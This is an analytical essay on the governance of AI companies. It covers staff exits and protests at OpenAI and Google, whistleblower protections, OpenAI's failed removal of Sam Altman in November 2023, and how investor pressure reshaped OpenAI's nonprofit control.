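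Several Google staff resigned over the company's military contracts. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the Pentagon deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how he proposed limits and oversight for government contracts and appealed to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. In June, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had left over the contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October, while the Pentagon contract was still in place, with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human". *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had first stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. According to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash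 Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026), the BBC spoke to several tech workers that month, including some who had recently resigned from DeepMind.

Protest achieved more at OpenAI, where staff objected to the company's own Pentagon deal and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologized for how "sloppy and opportunistic" the deal had been and promised to renegotiate parts of it. But customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time, so staff pressure may not have been the main cause. Legal experts told Nolan that OpenAI's terms looked stricter than Google's, although OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

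### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. In early 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and several colleagues, including leading contributors to the language model GPT-3. They made no public demands. Amodei later said on Lex Fridman's podcast that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

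The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI is close to a pure case of exit. OpenAI lost many of the senior people who might have argued for caution, and it continued to commercialize its models with Microsoft. It also gained a competitor whose founders could show by example what they thought OpenAI should do. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with a similar policy in May 2024. Anthropic's example may have encouraged the others, but the British government had also asked leading developers for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

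### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years.

Several team members and other safety staff left in early 2024, and Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on May 14. Sutskever did not complain publicly, but Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Journalist Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided the computing power it promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for much smaller amounts.

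OpenAI's promise of computing capacity to Leike's team was easier to evade than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if total capacity doubled each year, the promised amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total by July 2026. OpenAI also never specified how much the team would receive in any particular year, so Leike could not say it had missed a deadline.

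OpenAI dissolved the team within days of the resignations and moved its remaining members into other groups. Later that month, the board created a safety committee, which included Altman until September. In August, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety work across the company. This commitment is less generous than it sounds because it lets OpenAI count many other activities as safety work. The resignations therefore brought more formal oversight and a new promise, but the team that had needed the computing power no longer existed.

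Leike joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over its alignment work, followed in August.

### Paying people to leave quietly

Leike could criticize OpenAI in public, but many former colleagues thought they could not. On May 17, 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned.

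Staff could keep this equity by leaving quietly. This made exit less useful to everyone else, because colleagues, directors and regulators would see that a safety researcher had left but not learn why.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign the agreement even though he had almost $2 million at stake. His refusal helped Piper expose the agreements. Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take equity back, and evidence that it could exclude former employees from selling their shares.

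On May 23, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the departure agreement. It released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual, and said it would remove such terms from its standard exit paperwork. Some former employees had stayed silent for years to protect their equity, yet OpenAI gave up the terms within a week of their becoming public. This suggests that the agreements depended on secrecy at least as much as on legal force.

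### The "Right to Warn" letter and whistleblower law

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism. They also asked the companies to protect employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

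Existing American law was little help to AI company employees who wanted to report dangers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects employees who reveal corporate fraud, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, and courts can reinstate those fired for doing so. But building a dangerous model may break no law, so an employee who reports one may have no protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that the rules generally protect government employees better than employees of private companies, which build most of the leading models.

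California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and update their officers and directors on the reports at least quarterly. These updates give directors information that the chief executive does not control. OpenAI's board lacked such information when an employee had to stop a director in a hallway.

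California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models and notices a problem may have to rely on older laws. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who take their concerns to journalists, as Kokotajlo did.

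British law, which covers DeepMind's staff in London, is broader. It protects workers who disclose a danger to someone's health or safety if they reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law. The conditions are stricter for disclosures to the press.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover reports of serious dangers as well as legal violations, and would stop companies from making employees waive their rights by contract. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the pending proposals. They described a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so employees may hesitate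 to speak up even if the dismissal was justified. SB 53 helps with this problem in court, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Congress might also weaken the California law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House proposal from June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covers a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws. Senators were still negotiating the bill then (Rozen, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survived would depend on how broadly Congress worded the override and what it put in their place.

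Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people with a lot of equity. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries and recommends financial rewards as well as protection, anonymity and advice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers up to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. SB 53 offers no such reward, and its fines stop at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000 per violation, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo had risked.

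### Does leaving help?

On a pessimistic view, these departures remove a company's internal opposition. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. An executive who wants to move faster has a similar reason to be glad when cautious researchers resign. OpenAI's dissolution of the Superalignment team fits this view, as do Leike's and Schulman's moves to a company where many people already shared their concerns.

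Suppose the 15 researchers in the example join a smaller rival where 10 of the 25 staff want ten weeks of testing. Their side now has 25 of 40 votes and wins. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on which company builds the more dangerous models and whether the smaller company can influence the larger one. If each company's models could cause a catastrophe on their own, a very careful company would not make up for a careless one.

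On the optimistic view, people who leave create competitors and give the public information that forces companies to behave better. Events in 2024 support the claim about information. OpenAI changed its exit agreements after a former employee refused to sign one, and former employees made up most of the 13 who signed the "Right to Warn" letter. The California report then cited the letter, and SB 53's sponsor drew on the report in writing the law. None of this required a majority inside OpenAI. Hirschman came to see that exit could help voice. In a 1993 article on East Germany, he argued that the flight of thousands of citizens in 1989 set off the protests that brought down the government.

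The evidence on competition is more mixed. Anthropic gives cautious researchers somewhere to go, which should make their threats to leave OpenAI or Google more credible. It also showed in 2026 that an AI company could refuse the Pentagon's terms. Yet the Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google could point to its rivals when it accepted. A new competitor can also add to the race its founders feared. Anthropic has said it held back its Claude model in 2022 to avoid speeding up AI development, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

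Some AI company staff have kept raising concerns after colleagues left. OpenAI researchers raised the concerns that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, more than two years after the Superalignment team broke up. Resignations probably do weaken internal dissent at first, particularly when a whole team leaves. Their effects on the public and on the law can be larger, but they take longer and depend on the people who resigned being free to speak. A researcher who wants to influence a particular release will usually do better to organize colleagues before the decision and keep resignation as a threat.

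### What staff are loyal to

Hirschman mostly wrote about loyalty to the organization itself. At an AI company, people can also feel attached to its mission, their colleagues or its leader, and equity can keep them there even if they feel no attachment.

Researchers who believe in the mission have a reason to stay and argue, but they can also pursue the same goals at a rival with similar aims, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic. Attachment to colleagues also keeps people from leaving, but when someone they admire leaves, it can lead several of them to leave together, as it did when Amodei's group left OpenAI.

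Equity also delays exit, but it gives employees less reason to use voice. An employee whose shares are worth millions may want to avoid a public dispute that lowers their price, even if she agrees with the critics. She may also side with managers against a guardian body that wants to slow the company down.

Employees who are loyal to a leader can use the threat of exit against the people who formally control the company. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed. Many probably also cared about their colleagues, the mission and the value of their shares, and their signatures on the letter don't show which of these mattered most.

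## OpenAI's failed removal of its chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Sam Altman, and two of his closest colleagues had given them detailed complaints about him, but the directors still had to take him back within five days. The record of those days is unusually full because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in 2026 and brought out sworn testimony and private messages. This evidence has biases. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the documents, describes them as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, and some witnesses had a lot of money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has shares in the company worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

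### A majority against Altman

In early November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The three independent members, who held no equity in the company, were Helen Toner; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

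Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. A reader of the forum LessWrong posted the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever had considered removal impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, which gave him that majority.

The board's majority against Altman might not have lasted. In October, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought that publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported asking her to leave. If an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the board could have split three to three.

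The directors planned the dismissal in secret. Sutskever sent his memo on Altman's conduct to the independent directors alone, in a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". In the memo, he suggested several colleagues the directors could talk to, but he did not speak to them himself and didn't know whether anyone else had. He believed what Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told him, and he testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

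On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to trial evidence reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night.

### Friday to Wednesday

The directors told Altman of his removal at noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, and announced it immediately. OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company, working for Murati. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

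Murati told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded with a short public message saying that the company remained committed to the partnership and to "Mira and the team" (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). That weekend Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had promised Altman and Brockman to resign.

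By Altman's account, the directors were wavering by Saturday. He testified that "they asked me to come back the next morning", the Daily Journal reported. Fortune (2023) described a pressure campaign by angry investors to reinstate him. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication and was not a response to "malfeasance" or to any problem with the company's finances, safety or security (Axios, quoted in Tsai 2023).

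OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission, and that she said so even more directly than his paraphrase. He disagreed with her. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost immediately. Microsoft could probably have blocked a merger anyway, because its 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over such major decisions, according to GeekWire.

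On Saturday evening, Microsoft told Altman that it had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion. That sum, more than $30 million per employee, would have covered their pay and unvested equity.

Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday, November 19. D'Angelo had been trying to get the other directors to agree on a new board, but Altman and Nadella rejected the arrangement he proposed. The directors then issued a statement calling the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They replaced Murati, who had been working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Early on Monday, Altman texted Murati to ask how things were going. She answered "Directionally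 very bad" and told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

Nadella had by then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, November 20, OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board, threatening to move to Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Murati's name came first, and more than 500 people had signed by the time Windows Central updated *Microsoft hires OpenAI's Sam Altman after being fired as CEO last week* (2023) that morning. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman’s Shock Firing* put the count at roughly 650 of 700, and Field gives a final figure of more than 750, from a staff that press reports put at about 770.

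Sutskever also signed, and so demanded his own resignation. He announced that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported the same morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority, with three of the four remaining votes, but they had lost the support of the only director who worked at the company, whose complaints had set the dismissal in motion. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

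Altman spent much of Tuesday, November 21, texting with Microsoft executives about possible directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* identifies two whom Nadella opposed: Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, but Altman was asking Microsoft whether particular people would "be ok with you" while Microsoft was offering jobs to OpenAI's whole staff.

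Altman then proposed a board of three: D'Angelo, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers too "mercurial" to trust with Altman's future. Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". OpenAI announced the agreement late that night, by then Wednesday, November 22, on the East Coast.

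### What the directors got in return

The directors conceded only in part. The staff had demanded that all of them resign, but D'Angelo stayed, and he was still on the nonprofit's board in May 2026. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without their board seats, and the new board had to commission an independent review of the events. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, according to the messages to staff in Altman and Taylor, *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

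The review was the most valuable of these terms to the directors who left, because someone else might examine their evidence and act on it. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal, and that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry and had not warned the company's main partners, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond.

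According to the summary, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is a weak endorsement of Altman, because hardly any conduct obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive, and directors can reasonably dismiss someone they no longer trust even when they don't have to. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. At the trial, however, Altman said he doubted that a lack of candor was the full reason for his removal.

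The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In an essay for *The Economist* that May, they argued that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety researchers were bad signs for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself.

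Altman regained his board seat on the day the review's findings came out, so his concession in giving it up lasted less than four months. The new directors who joined with him included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in the November texts. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on the company's mission. A hotline might have given the old directors information they learned only by chance, but it would not have protected them from a staff walkout.

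### Why a mass walkout was believable

An employee who disliked the board's decision still had a reason to hesitate before resigning. If few colleagues followed, she would have given up a very good job for nothing. If most of them left, she would not want to stay behind at a company that could no longer train its models. Suppose her payoffs are as follows:

| | Few others leave | Most others leave |
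|---|---|---|
| She stays | 10 | 1 |
| She leaves, with Microsoft's offer | 6 | 6 |
| She leaves, without an offer of that kind | 2 | 2 |

If she gives a mass exit probability p, staying is worth 10(1 − p) + p, or 10 − 9p, on average. With Microsoft's offer, leaving is worth 6, so she does better by leaving if p exceeds 4/9. If leaving were worth only 2, p would have to exceed 8/9. An employee who thinks a mass exit has a 50% chance expects 5.5 from staying, so she leaves only if she can go to Microsoft.

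Economists call this a coordination problem. If employees all expect their colleagues to stay, they stay and each get a payoff of 10, but if they all expect a walkout, they leave and each get 6. A company can therefore lose its staff even if they would all rather stay together. Microsoft's offer could work even if it was worse than a job at a healthy OpenAI, as long as it was good enough that a moderate fear of being left behind would make people go.

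Microsoft was also unusually well placed to attract OpenAI's staff, because a team that moved there could have resumed its work sooner than at most other companies. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, and Nadella had said on Friday that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under its agreement with OpenAI.

Expectations changed quickly because the protest was public. Hundreds of employees posted hearts to support Altman's reinstatement, and many posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Each could see how many others had posted, and knew that the others could see it too. The letter then added a count of signatures. An employee who put the chance of a mass exit at 30 percent on Sunday would have preferred to stay, since staying would have been worth 7.3 to her and moving to Microsoft 6. If seeing 500 signatures raised her estimate to 50 percent, she would have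 preferred to leave, and the employees' threat, which had been partly a bluff, would have become more real.

Signing the letter was a much smaller commitment than resigning, however. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign", and anyone who signed could still stay if the board held firm. The first few dozen signers risked annoying directors who might keep their seats, but by the time 700 had signed, not signing was probably riskier when Altman came back. Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that some employees feared retaliation if they opposed Altman. Late signatures are therefore weak evidence that the signers were ready to leave. In December 2023, Business Insider reported that some employees had never wanted to work at Microsoft and had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

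The directors could not be sure of this at the time, and the threat could work even if some signers did not mean it. If only half of them had meant it, OpenAI would still have lost nearly half of its staff, and many of the others might then have followed. The threat was never tested because the board gave way. Altman told staff a week later that the company had not lost a single employee.

Microsoft didn't want to carry out the plan either. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. On Monday morning, Murati had asked him to show support publicly so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk). Microsoft's preparations made its offer believable, which helped it avoid a $25 billion bill.

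Employees also had a financial reason to want the company intact. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy shares from its staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation that spring. Journalists soon reported that the sale was in danger. On the podcast, Toner listed it among the employees' motives, along with affection for colleagues and belief in the work. The sale gave employees a strong reason to demand Altman's return but a poor reason to quit, since a mass exit would have wrecked it. It therefore explains why they signed the letter better than it would explain a real plan to leave, unless they expected Microsoft to make up the loss. OpenAI completed a sale on similar terms a few months after Altman came back.

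### Whether the board could have won

One explanation is that the directors were bound to lose because the people and money OpenAI depended on could go elsewhere. Microsoft's plan for a subsidiary, ready about a day and a half after the dismissal, supports this. So does the behavior of Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman as well as anyone. At the trial he still defended his reasons for backing the dismissal, saying that no grand goal was achievable in an "environment where executives don’t have the correct information". Yet he signed the letter and later voted to reinstate Altman, as The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports. A better explanation from the board could hardly have changed his mind, because he had written much of the case himself. He gave in because keeping Altman out threatened OpenAI, and he told the court that he had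 put his life into the company and "didn’t want it to be destroyed".

The evidence about funding is weaker. Investors wanted Altman back, but on Sunday Nadella said publicly that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and looked forward to working with Shear. He did not publicly threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power, though the directors must have realized how much they depended on it.

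A board that is willing to lose the company can, in principle, ignore a threat to destroy it. Toner seems to have come closest to this view. According to Fortune (2023), a lawyer for OpenAI told her that she would breach her duties if she did not resign immediately, since the dismissal might bring the company down. She disagreed, because the directors of a nonprofit owe their loyalty to its mission. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff undermined that argument in practice. OpenAI's collapse might have slowed work that the directors considered badly supervised if the researchers had scattered, but together at Microsoft they would have continued the same work under the same leader, with no nonprofit above them.

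Others blamed the defeat on avoidable errors. Nadella called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to be candid about. Scott had to guess at the reason. He told colleagues on Sunday that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss", according to an email published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), which made the dismissal sound like a quarrel between two employees. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced and had accepted poor legal advice. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale likewise found that the directors did not foresee how much they would destabilize the company.

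Choosing Murati was perhaps the most damaging error. The directors gave her less than 24 hours' notice and had no assurance that she would defend the decision, although she had supplied much of the evidence for it. According to Toner, Murati did not want to serve unless the board could make the decision look legitimate, and did not understand that her own support would do that. Toner testified that Murati was watching for the direction of the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Murati had told staff on Friday that she shared the board's concerns, some of them would surely have been slower to side with Altman. She may have had good reasons for keeping quiet. She maintained that her criticisms had been about management, and they did not necessarily mean that she wanted Altman fired.

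Some of the directors' errors came from the power Altman held, which they were trying to overcome. They could not consult executives, prepare investors or test a successor's loyalty without risking that Altman would find out and stop them. Toner gave this reason for the secrecy on the podcast, and Sutskever gave it under oath. But the need for secrecy can't explain why the directors said so little once Altman knew. They could have published a few documented examples over the weekend, or at least shown them to Shear. They may have wanted to protect Murati as a source, or feared a lawsuit. Their case was also hard to summarize because, according to Toner's testimony, it rested on a "pattern of behavior" and not any one action (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

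Employees may also have thought the directors were wrong. Their letter said the way the board had acted "undermined our mission and company". The best evidence for this view is the resignation of Pachocki and other researchers on Friday. They left two days before Microsoft's public offer, without knowing how many colleagues would follow, so they took a far greater risk than they would have by signing a letter. Yet they and nearly everyone else judged the decision without having seen the grounds for it. Hardly any of the signers had read Sutskever's memo, which would have made their judgment more informative.

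Opposition to the board did not always mean confidence in Altman. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, publicly called on the directors to resign, but six months later he left the company himself over safety concerns.

These explanations overlap, and a single case can't show how much each contributed. If the board had given detailed reasons, half as many employees might have signed, or the staff might have dismissed the reasons as excuses. Without Microsoft's offer, employees might have backed down, or they might have gone to Google and startups. Employees were promising to resign before Microsoft offered them jobs, so the offer did not create the revolt, although it probably made it much larger. Sutskever and Murati knew the evidence and still signed, so ignorance of the board's reasons cannot fully explain the revolt.

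When Altman returned, he told employees that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". He was being gracious, but he may also have been right. OpenAI might have been able to replace his skills and his personal ties to investors and suppliers within a few months. The directors did not have that long, because they stood to lose the staff that week.

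## How the need for capital changed the OpenAI nonprofit's control

OpenAI's staff defeated its directors in five days in November 2023. Investors gained influence over the nonprofit more slowly. They did not need votes on its board because the company had to keep raising money, and investors could attach conditions each time.

Suppose a nonprofit AI lab can achieve 50 units of progress on its mission with donations alone. An investor offers money that would raise this to 100, in return for concessions that would reduce it by 30. The directors accept, since 70 is better than 50. The lab then hires staff and orders computers that it can pay for only by raising more money, and the next investors want further concessions. If the directors refuse, the lab shrinks, its best people leave, and it achieves only 20. If they agree, it achieves 45. They agree again, and the lab achieves less than if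 it had never taken investment, although each decision was sensible when the directors made it.

Directors who foresaw the second round would have turned down the first. Directors can also get better terms if investors compete, or if the law forbids what an investor wants. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede a point, because the other side has no reason to hold out for something she cannot give.

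### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to disregard the harm they do, even when most of their shareholders would rather prevent it. In their example, a company can earn $100 without polluting or earn $150 and cause $60 of damage. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean option if

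100 > 150 − 60λ

This requires λ to be above 5/6. Suppose most shareholders are that public-spirited, so the company stays clean and its shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for all the shares and announces that, once he has control, anyone who refused will have to sell for the equivalent of $110. A small shareholder knows that her decision almost certainly won't affect the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it. If the bid succeeds, she gets more by having accepted. If it fails, she can sell at the bid price and buy her shares back at the lower market price. Everyone therefore sells, and the bidder switches to the dirty option and makes $30.

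No buyer has a similar reason to clean up a dirty company, because they would have to pay $150 for a business that would then earn $100. A board that wants to keep its job may choose the dirty option before any bidder appears.

Hart and Zingales acknowledged that American law now makes such a takeover bid very difficult, partly because of poison pills. They thought some drift might continue because directors wrongly believe they must maximize the share price. To prevent this drift, a founder could keep control through dual-class shares, let like-minded directors choose their successors, or give a large block of shares to a foundation, as the founder of the brewer Carlsberg did.

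OpenAI's nonprofit directors chose their own successors, and no bidder could buy the nonprofit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that it was still vulnerable to pressure from employees and suppliers who held equity. An AI startup needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power but has too little cash to pay for them, so it pays partly in equity. Employees on a fixed salary and suppliers waiting to be paid want the company to be stable, but equity gives them a reason to favor riskier and more profitable plans. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. The article calls them "superstakeholders" and argues that the safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic built for their boards don't protect against them.

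One remedy the paper considers is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals, but such goals are hard to measure and some harms may appear long after the shares vest. Another is to borrow from lenders who would forgive the debt if the company kept to its mission, but few lenders would offer anything close to the sums AI developers need.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI raised about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit, which was far too little for the models it wanted to build. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which capped each investor's return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

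The caps on investors' returns were generous. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion, so a cap at that level would matter only if OpenAI became one of the largest companies in the world. Later investors had lower caps, but press reports in 2023 said OpenAI would let the caps rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years.

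The nonprofit also had a special claim on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had achieved it. These terms protected the charity most if AI became extraordinarily powerful and profitable, which was the outcome its founders cared about most. An investor hoping for that outcome would most want to remove these terms.

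### Funding that depended on a new structure

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional for-profit company within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

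SoftBank set a tighter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Neither SoftBank nor the 2024 investors could outvote the nonprofit's directors, but they could make it very expensive for the directors to keep the existing structure, because OpenAI was by then planning its spending around the money.

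Microsoft had a different kind of leverage because OpenAI needed its agreement to change the terms of Microsoft's earlier investments. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, judged that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, now including AGI, and that an independent panel would verify any claim to have reached AGI. OpenAI gained more freedom to raise capital and to buy computing power elsewhere, but its nonprofit lost the right to withhold AGI from Microsoft, its largest investor.

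### Why the nonprofit kept control

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business, although investors had not asked it to. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had been reviewing the plan since 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, as representing OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". It credits the change of plan to prompting by Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta.

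Nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and former employees filed a court brief defending the original nonprofit form. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI said the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans.

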